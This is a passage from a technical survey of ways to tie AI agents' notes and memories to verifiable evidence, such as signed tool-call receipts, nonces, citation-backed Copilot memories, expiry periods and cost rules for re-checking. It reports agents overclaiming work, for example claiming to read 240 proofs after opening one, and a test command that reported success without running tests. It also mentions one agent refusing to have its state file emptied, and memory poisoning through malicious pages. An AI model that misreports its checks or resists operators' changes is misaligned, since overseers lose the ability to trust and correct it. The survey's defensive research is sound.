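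Looking up a receipt that doesn't exist should always fail, so the expected figure is 100%, not 94.2%. The remaining 5.8% probably slipped through earlier, when the software had to work out which call a claim referred to.

Inserted errors are also easier to catch than many natural ones. Basu made them by editing correct answers, for instance by changing "three emails" to "five emails", so most of them contradict something the software was designed to compare. But in the OverclaimBench run where an agent opened one proof and reported reading 240, the receipt for that one proof would have been genuine. None of the inserted errors involves a real but inadequate check like this.

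NABAOS also relies on the model to tag its claims honestly. Claude models included the tags about 92% of the time and open-weight models about 85%. The software treats an untagged response as having no evidence. A model that tagged a guess as direct tool output could get it past the check for inferences, though Basu notes that the software can catch missing receipts and wrong counts without tags. The test doesn't show what happens when a model tags carelessly or learns which tags pass the checks.

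### Reports that models wrote themselves

*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) tested a similar system partly on reports that models had written. The system runs as a separate program between the agent and its tools, so the agent's process never holds the signing key. Its receipts distinguish calls that never ran (for example, because the input was invalid) from calls that ran and failed, and neither kind can support a claim of success. A small model picks out sentences that claim a completed action, and ordinary software then looks for a receipt from a successful call with the same kind of action and target, such as a file name.

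The system correctly judged 93.2% of a fixed set of 250 cases. Maxwell then had two models make 60 live reports on tool calls, some of which had failed or gone to the wrong target. The system caught 25 of the 26 unsupported reports but also rejected 13 of the 34 supported ones. This 38% false alarm rate would be hard to tolerate, and it is far above the 4% that Basu found on edited text. The systems and cases differ, so the use of live reports may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is a good reason not to rely on results from tests with inserted errors.

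The system would probably also miss the billing header. It requires receipts only for claims of changing something outside the conversation, such as sending an email, and reading a configuration changes nothing. Its rule for stored memories is closer to what is needed for notes. The memory store rejects entries without a valid signature, and the software provides no way to sign the model's own narration as narration. In a test, it blocked all 50 attempts to save narration and all 50 attempts to save entries signed with forged keys.

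### Four other ways to tie claims to evidence

Several other designs from 2026 differ in who vouches for the evidence and what they link it to. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) uses receipts to decide whether an agent may declare a task complete. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ties each claim in an answer to the exact passage behind it. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) has the called service, rather than the agent's own harness, sign the receipt. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) attaches an agent's session logs to the resulting code change.

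| Design | Who signs | What it ties together | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | Nobody; hashes reveal later changes | Each required answer, its receipts and the calculation between them | How often agents stopped too early |
| Hu and colleagues | Nobody; hashes reveal later changes | The claim's words, the source passage and version, and the run | How often software noticed swapped evidence |
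| Figuera | The called service | The agent's access token, the input, the output and the result | Speed and size |
| Kainan and Hershman | The software that runs the agent | The session logs and the resulting code change | Nothing yet |

Liu calls the first design *evidence-carrying termination*. Before the task begins, someone other than the agent writes a contract that lists the required answers, the entities and dates they must cover, and the calculations the agent may use. To finish, the agent submits a certificate that cites receipts for every answer. Software checks that the cited calls succeeded and covered what the contract requires, then repeats each calculation. If any check fails, the agent has to continue. For the billing note, a contract could require the current value of the format setting, and a receipt for an edited heading would not satisfy it.

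In 288 test cases with a planted fault, this software never let an agent finish wrongly, while a stopping check taken from existing agent code did so in 252. Liu designed the faults around the same requirements that the software enforces, so this result mostly confirms that the software works as intended. A later experiment with live agents is more informative. With the software, agents with an unfinished task stopped too early in 0 of 66 runs, compared with 40 of 66 under the existing controller. Agents using the software also completed slightly more tasks with proper support, 97 of 132 compared with 92. Each run took about one more turn and cost about a quarter of a cent more.

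Hu and colleagues deal with genuine evidence that belongs to something else. For example, an answer might cite a real passage, and the log might show a real call that had nothing to do with the claim. Their receipt therefore contains one hash computed from the claim's exact position in the answer, the passage, the source version and the sequence of events up to the answer. The software caught 1,275 of 1,280 attempts to swap one of these parts for a valid part from elsewhere. When the system kept citations and logs separately, it caught only 18% of the swaps that moved a claim. The full design also rejected 99.5% of outdated passages, so it would be useful for the billing note, whose source label gives no version.

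Checking that the evidence is intact doesn't establish that the passage supports the claim. Hu and colleagues tested a simple word-matching rule on 16 unsupported claims that shared enough words with the cited passage, and it accepted all 16. They use one program to decide whether the evidence is intact and another to judge whether it supports the claim. A stricter judge reduced wrong acceptances from 32.3% to 7.3% on 384 pairs of claims and passages.

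Liu's method and the one by Hu and colleagues both rely on trusting the software that records the calls. Figuera's protocol, Sello, avoids this because whoever runs the agent could alter that record. Instead, the service that the agent calls signs a receipt with its own key, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log that nobody can rewrite without being detected. Creating a receipt takes about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one takes 0.28, not counting the time to reach the log. Each receipt is 467 bytes.

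A receipt from the billing service would be excellent evidence of what the service returns, better than the gateway configuration. But Figuera states that no service has adopted the protocol, and services have little reason to. A service could also collude with whoever runs the agent to sign a false receipt. The protocol doesn't cover local files, because no service is involved when the agent opens one.

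Kainan and Hershman, who work at the software company JFrog, build on *in-toto*, an existing format for signed statements about how software was made. Each statement identifies a subject by its hash and contains claims about it. In their design, the subject is usually a saved code change, and the claims include which sessions contributed to it, with a hash of each session's log. If the billing note were in the project's repository, a reader could go from the edit of 28 November to that session's log and see that the agent never opened the configuration. The reader could also use the hash to check whether anyone had altered the log since. Transcripts often disappear before notes do, but this is less likely if the team keeps the logs in a separate store, as the design requires. The statement also has a field for a prose summary of the work. If a model writes that summary, signing the statement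 does not make the summary more reliable.

### Proving that a check is recent

A signed receipt can still be old, and its date is reliable only if the clock that set it is. *Remote attestation*, in which a device proves its state to someone who can't inspect it, has the same problem. *RFC 9334*, which describes an architecture for remote attestation, gives three ways to show that the evidence is recent. The device can sign a timestamp if it has a trustworthy clock. A third party can regularly send out identifiers for the current period, which the device includes in its evidence. The person requesting the evidence can also send a *nonce*, an unpredictable value used once, which the device signs along with its claims. Because the device couldn't have known the nonce in advance, it must have signed after receiving it.

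For an agent's note, the reader's software would send a nonce, and the harness would return it in a signed statement that the billing format is XML. The returned nonce proves that the harness signed the statement today, but the harness may have stored the value on 29 October. The RFC Editor's document warns about this case and makes the signer responsible for ensuring the values are still fresh. To prove a recent check, the harness has to receive the nonce, then open the configuration, then sign what it found. The reader has to trust the harness to follow that order.

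A nonce shows only that the signature came after a certain moment. Sello's public log can supply the other limit. A service can put any date it likes in a receipt, but it can't change when the log accepted it, so Figuera uses the log's time to decide which receipts to reject after someone steals a service's key. With both, a reader would know that

time of the nonce < time of the signature ≤ time of the log entry

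A team that runs its own harness doesn't need any of this, because it can use the harness's clock. Nonces are useful when notes come from another organisation's agents.

### Real calls that check nothing

A genuine receipt for a tool call may still provide no evidence for a label. In the project with the outdated folder, Claude Sonnet's test command ran no tests but reported success, so a rule that requires only a successful call would have labelled the code as tested. The algorithm avoids this error only if it checks the output, for example by requiring that at least one test ran.

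For simple claims, software could find bad tests automatically. It would copy the configuration, change XML to JSON in the copy, and run the test on both. A proper test passes on the original and fails on the copy. A search for the word "billing" passes on both, so the software could reject it. Programmers use the same method, called mutation testing, to find weak tests for their code.

Labels computed from tool calls won't work for a claim like "the proof is correct". The agents that restated a faulty proof in its correct form had opened the right file, and no log of their tool calls could have shown that they weren't really checking the proof. An accurate label in such a case describes the action, such as "opened all 240 files on 28 November", and leaves out the judgement. *MemGuard* (2026), which turns agents' past work into reusable memories, stores what the runtime could detect, such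 as a passed test or a tool error, in one field and a verifier's opinion in another.

### Signed statements that are false

*CATP* (2026), a design for authorising agents' actions, acknowledges that its signed receipts can't prove that the host was honest or carried out the steps in the stated order. A receipt also can't correct errors in the data a tool returns. In Basu's test, 1.3% of the claims marked "fully verified" were wrong, mostly because of such errors.

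When an agent signs notes with its own identity, the signature proves even less. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, point out that it identifies the writer but doesn't show what the note came from. An agent can read a malicious web page, summarise it and store the summary with a valid signature. In their tests, a defence that used only signatures failed against two of three kinds of attack on an agent's memory. The same problem arises without an attacker when an honest agent signs its own guess.

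For a team that uses its own agents, signatures are probably the less important half of these designs. Most of the benefit comes from having the harness record the check time where the agent can't edit it, which an ordinary database with the right permissions allows. Signatures matter once records leave the team, or if the team doesn't trust whoever runs the harness.

### Calls that leave no receipt

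Logs can have gaps. Maxwell's system records only the calls that pass through it, so an agent that can also run commands directly on the computer can read or change files without leaving a receipt. In *Proof of Execution*, Rhodes and Kang (2026) argue that a record is complete if only the component that carries out and logs the actions has the credentials to perform them. If the harness alone can open the gateway configuration, the agent can't read it unobserved. Restricting access this way is practical for a payment system but much less so for a coding agent, which needs broad access to files to be useful.

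If a check is missing from the log, the algorithm returns "unchecked" or an older date, and someone repeats the check unnecessarily. A missing change to the source is worse, because a stale claim can keep the label "checked". The algorithm therefore compares the source itself with the last output instead of searching the log for edits. The engineer's change on 15 November never passed through the agent's harness, but it would still have changed the setting's hash.

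Receipts also have to last as long as the notes that depend on them. Storing them is practical, since 100,000 receipts of Sello's size would take up less than 50 megabytes. But Sello keeps only hashes of the input and output, and the algorithm needs the value that the agent saw, so a receipt for a note should also include that value.

### Deciding which call supports which claim

The algorithm assumes that somebody has written a test for each claim, but writing those tests is the hardest step because most notes are prose. "The billing service returns XML" translates easily into a setting and a value, but "the payment code is fragile" doesn't, and no single tool call would show it to be false.

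Every system here has to match claims to tool calls somehow, and most of their errors seem to come from this step. Maxwell's false alarms came from matching free text to receipts, and Tether's failures came from links that a model didn't find. Liu avoids the problem by having someone write the contract in advance, which suits a defined task better than a notebook that grows during the work. Stricter matching also leaves more claims without support. On kinds of wording held out for testing, Hu and colleagues' stricter judge reduced wrong acceptances from 34.9% to 9.4%, but it found support for only 44.8% of the claims, compared with 57.8% under word matching.

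A model could write the tests when it writes the note. It would sometimes write bad ones, which would bring back some of the unreliability the design was meant to remove. But a bad test is easier to catch than a false "verified" label, because a person can read the test and software can run it on an altered copy of the source. Claims that nobody can write a test for should stay "unchecked", and in many projects that may be most of them.

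## Re-checking when a record is read

An agent can check a claim before relying on it, even if nobody has written a test for it. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) recommends that agents treat anything they retrieve from memory as a hypothesis until they have checked it against the live environment. If the agent that uses the billing note in December opens the gateway configuration, it finds JSON and the false date in the header does no harm, but getting the agent to check is difficult.

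### Memories stored with citations

*Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) describes how several agents of Copilot, a coding assistant, share memories. Each memory contains a fact, a reason for keeping it, and citations to the lines of code that support it. At the start of a session, software puts the project's most recent memories into the prompt and tells the agent to read the cited lines before applying a memory. If the code contradicts a memory, or a citation points to lines that don't exist, the prompt encourages the agent to store a corrected version. If the cited code supports the memory and the memory is useful, the agent stores it again to refresh its timestamp.

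Suppose the billing note were a Copilot memory that cited the line setting the format in a configuration file in the same project. The December agent would open that line, see JSON and correct the memory. The heading edit of 28 November would make no difference, because the instruction to check applies to memories of any age. The agent also wouldn't have to choose which memories to check, a choice agents made badly in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*.

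The refreshed timestamp is less dependable, because an agent could store the memory again without reading the cited lines, and the timestamp would then not be a check time. A false date would also keep the memory in use, since the newest memories go into the prompt. Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code* describes the current version, in which the agent can upvote a memory it has verified and downvote an outdated one. GitHub deletes memories that go unused for 28 days, and a successful check followed by use may reset that timer. An upvote would be much better evidence if the harness accepted it only with a receipt showing that the agent had read the cited file.

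Downvoting a memory doesn't delete it, so later agents may still see the old version beside the new one, which can make their answers less accurate. Murshed compared two stores that returned the same statement first for every query, but only one also returned outdated versions below it. When no dates were shown, the outdated versions lowered the accuracy of the two models that answered from these results by 29.5 and 65.6 percentage points.

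GitHub reports that agents with memory got 90% of their pull requests merged, against 83% for agents without it. Positive feedback on code reviews was 77% with memory and 75% without. Neither comparison shows whether checking the citations helped, because testing that would require a third group with memories but no instruction to check them. GitHub also planted false memories whose citations pointed to irrelevant or nonexistent code, and says the agents found and corrected them in every case. It doesn't say how many cases there were. A citation to a missing line is also easier to notice than one to a line that still looks right.

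### Warnings on old notes

Claude Code leaves more of the decision to the model. *Temporal Freshness & Verification*, a third-party walk-through of the program's source code, describes a warning on old notes, in addition to the timestamps Anthropic added to memory files in March 2026. Anthropic's guide to memory doesn't mention this warning. When the agent recalls a memory, the software calculates the file's age in whole days from its modification date. If the file is more than one day old, the software adds a reminder with its age, a warning that claims about code may be outdated, and an instruction to verify them against the current code. A separate instruction explains how, for example by searching for any function the memory names.

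Claude Code's warning is more specific than the general reminder about elapsed time that had little effect in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. It also saves the model from calculating the record's age. But nobody seems to have published a comparison of Claude Code with and without the warning, so its effect is unknown.

If the billing note were one of these memory files, an agent reading it on 27 November would be warned that it was 29 days old. The heading edit the next day would remove the warning for two days. By 1 December the warning would return but give the note's age as three days, even though the agent had last opened the configuration 33 days earlier. The model would still see the instruction to verify, but would have less reason to treat it as urgent.

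Anthropic also limits what can go stale by having Claude skip facts it can derive from the code, so a setting in the project's own configuration shouldn't be in these memories. For instruction files, users can run an audit in which Claude looks for contradictions and for references to files or commands that don't exist. This could catch an outdated test path like the one in pyflow, but it would probably miss the sentence about XML because the file it refers to still exists.

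### Expiry periods for different kinds of fact

Some facts go stale much faster than others, so some memory systems let different kinds of fact age at different rates. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) estimates these rates from how often new values replace old ones in medical records. In its example of a melanoma patient, a blood pressure reading has a shelf life of 4 days, a treatment 98 days, and the status of a gene mutation 3,847 days.

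*Fortunate Recall* (2026) uses a much narrower range of half-lives for a personal assistant's memories, from 4 days for logistics to 19 days for identity and close relationships. At these rates, a memory about the user's identity keeps 34% of its strength after a month and 0.2% after six months. Few people's identities change that fast, so these numbers make more sense as a guide to how prominent a memory should be than as the chance that it is still true.

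A system that sets expiry periods by kind of fact also has to decide which kind each memory contains. In *Caching for the Future* (2026), a language model does this when it stores the memory. It chooses among four types, ranging from stable facts to passing details, and estimates how quickly the memory will lose its value. If the model fails, a keyword rule classifies the memory instead, for instance treating one that contains "today" as a passing detail. The expiry period is therefore another label that a model writes without checking. If the model classed the sentence about XML as a stable fact, that sentence could go unchecked for a long time.

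Suppose configuration facts expire after 14 days. The billing claim was actually checked on 29 October, so it expired on 12 November and the December agent should check it again. If the agent counted from the date in the header instead, the claim would wrongly seem valid until 12 December.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) finds no evidence-backed interval for refreshing a search index of a project's code, but suggests that teams consider how often the code changes and how much harm stale results would do. It also describes a gate that compares the current file with the indexed version and, if they differ, withholds the indexed passage from the model. The comparison has to use the files as they are now, because a developer may have made changes that aren't yet in the project's saved history.

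### State files that only point

A note can also leave out the value and record only where to find it. The calligraphy business in *The Agent That Reads Its Own Diary* replaced some of its agents' state files with short instructions to fetch the agent's working state from version control, past transcripts and live configuration.

The billing note would become "For the billing format, see the gateway configuration". It would contain no value that could become outdated and no date to renew. The pointer could still break if someone moved the file, but a failed lookup is usually easier to notice than an outdated value. The drawback is that an agent would have to look up a setting every time it needed it, even if the setting hadn't changed in years.

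Emptying the files caused other problems. Some contained lessons that the agents had recorded nowhere else, so later sessions would have lost them. One agent refused to have its file emptied for this reason. The business now moves lasting lessons to a permanent place first, using a temporary holding area, but fourteen lessons piled up in one agent's holding area before anyone added a startup message that counts them. New sessions also began without information about the state of the work, so software now generates a summary at startup. These are one firm's observations, but the risk of losing lessons is general. For example, a configuration file can show that the format is JSON, but not that an earlier attempt to switch formats failed or why.

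### When a check is worth its cost

Checking everything would make these choices unnecessary, but checks take time and money. Let *p* be the chance that a record is stale, *L* the cost of acting on it if it is, and *c* the cost of a check. Relying on the record costs *pL* on average. A check costs *c* and, if it always finds the current value, prevents the loss. The agent should therefore check when

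*p* × *L* > *c*

If changes arrive at a constant rate *r*, the freshness formula gives *p* = 1 − exp(−*rt*) for a record last checked *t* days ago.

Suppose that a setting like the billing format changes every 50 days on average, so that *r* is 0.02 per day, and that code written for the wrong format takes 60 minutes to repair. The agent has no access to the configuration, so a check takes ten minutes of an engineer's time. On 1 December, the two dates lead to opposite decisions:

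| Date used | Age of the record | Chance that it is stale | Average cost of relying on it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 October, the last check | 33 days | 48% | 29 minutes | Check |
| 28 November, the last edit | 3 days | 6% | 3.5 minutes | Don't check |

With the false date, the agent saves 10 minutes by skipping the check, then loses 60 because the format has changed. Under these assumptions, a check becomes worthwhile when the record is about nine days old. If the agent edits the record at least once every nine days and renews the date each time, the rule will never trigger a check.

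The false date changes the decision only when a mistake would waste between about 21 and 172 minutes. Below that range, neither date justifies a check, and above it both do. Faster checks also reduce the danger. If the agent could open the configuration itself in a few seconds, the rule would require a check even with the false date. This is a good reason to give agents direct access to the sources their notes cite.

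The harm a mistake does depends on the action as well as the record. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a stored address that is good enough for sending routine documents but needs confirming before the agent ships something valuable. The paper also shows that a check is worthless if it can't change what the agent does. In the billing case, an agent that writes code for XML whatever the check finds loses either 60 minutes or nothing, and the average is 29 minutes with or without the check. The agent gains only if it writes different code when it finds JSON. If it planned to support both formats anyway, checking would be a waste, however old the note.

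Real checks can also be wrong, and an agent may be able to decline a task. Suppose the engineer answers from memory and is right 90% of the time. If the engineer confirms XML, the chance that the note is stale falls from 48% to about 9%:

0.48 × 0.1 ÷ (0.48 × 0.1 + 0.52 × 0.9) ≈ 0.09

If declining the task would lose 30 minutes and a mistake would lose more than about 320, going ahead is too risky even after a confirmation. The agent should then decline without asking, or find a more reliable check.

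Wang and colleagues built these ideas into AMV-Guard, software that decides before each action whether the agent should proceed, check or decline. They tested it on 100 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, running each task once with accurate memories and once with stale ones.

| Policy | Runs with a harmful action | Tasks completed | Average cost of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 19.5% | 35.5% | 0 |
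| Always check | 8.5% | 11.0% | 5.60 |
| AMV-Guard | 10.0% | 28.0% | 2.09 |

Checking every time more than halved the harm but let through only 55% of safe actions. AMV-Guard avoided most of the same harm while completing far more tasks. A simpler, static version did about as well, completing 30.5% of tasks with harm in 10.5% of runs, so the test supports selective checking more than it supports AMV-Guard's particular method of selection.

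AMV-Guard estimates the chance of an error partly from how recent a memory is, so a falsely renewed date could distort the estimate too. *Ask the World Before Acting* (2026) describes a similar system, EnvProbe, which takes into account how much a remembered fact matters to the task and the planned action, how stale the fact is, and the agent's stated confidence in it. That confidence is no more reliable than a "verified" label the agent writes itself.

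### Sources that can't settle the question

Some claims have no source to reopen. When Copilot recalls a user's preference, there is no code to compare it with, and GitHub says it uses "its best judgment" to confirm that the preference still applies. For such claims, updating the memory when new information arrives may matter more than checking it later. Chao and colleagues argue that memory systems in general should retire stale entries as they write new ones instead of relying on correction at query time. This approach suits their scenarios, but not unannounced changes like the one to the gateway configuration.

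Other checks are slow or alter what they test. If an agent tests the billing service by sending a trial payment, it creates a payment. Rebuilding a search index can take longer than an agent can wait. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends putting a time limit on the rebuild and reporting an explicit failure when it runs out, so that the agent knows it has no current result. A plain text search of the live files may answer the question in the meantime.

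The cited text can also remain in place after the claim has stopped being true. If an engineer added a setting that overrides the line setting the format to XML, an agent that read only the cited line would confirm the wrong format. *MemTrace* (2026), a memory system for coding agents, therefore uses the link between a memory and a file to show where to check. In its case study, the linked file changed long after the agent stored the memory, and only a later test run provided evidence about the updated code.

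Citations work least well for rules. One of GitHub's examples is a memory that a version number must match in three places, with a citation to each. Matching numbers are consistent with the rule but don't prove that the team still requires it. If one number differs, either the team has dropped the rule or a developer has broken it, and the agent needs the memory most in the second case. The agent can't tell which has happened from the lines alone, so the memory should also cite wherever the team recorded its decision.
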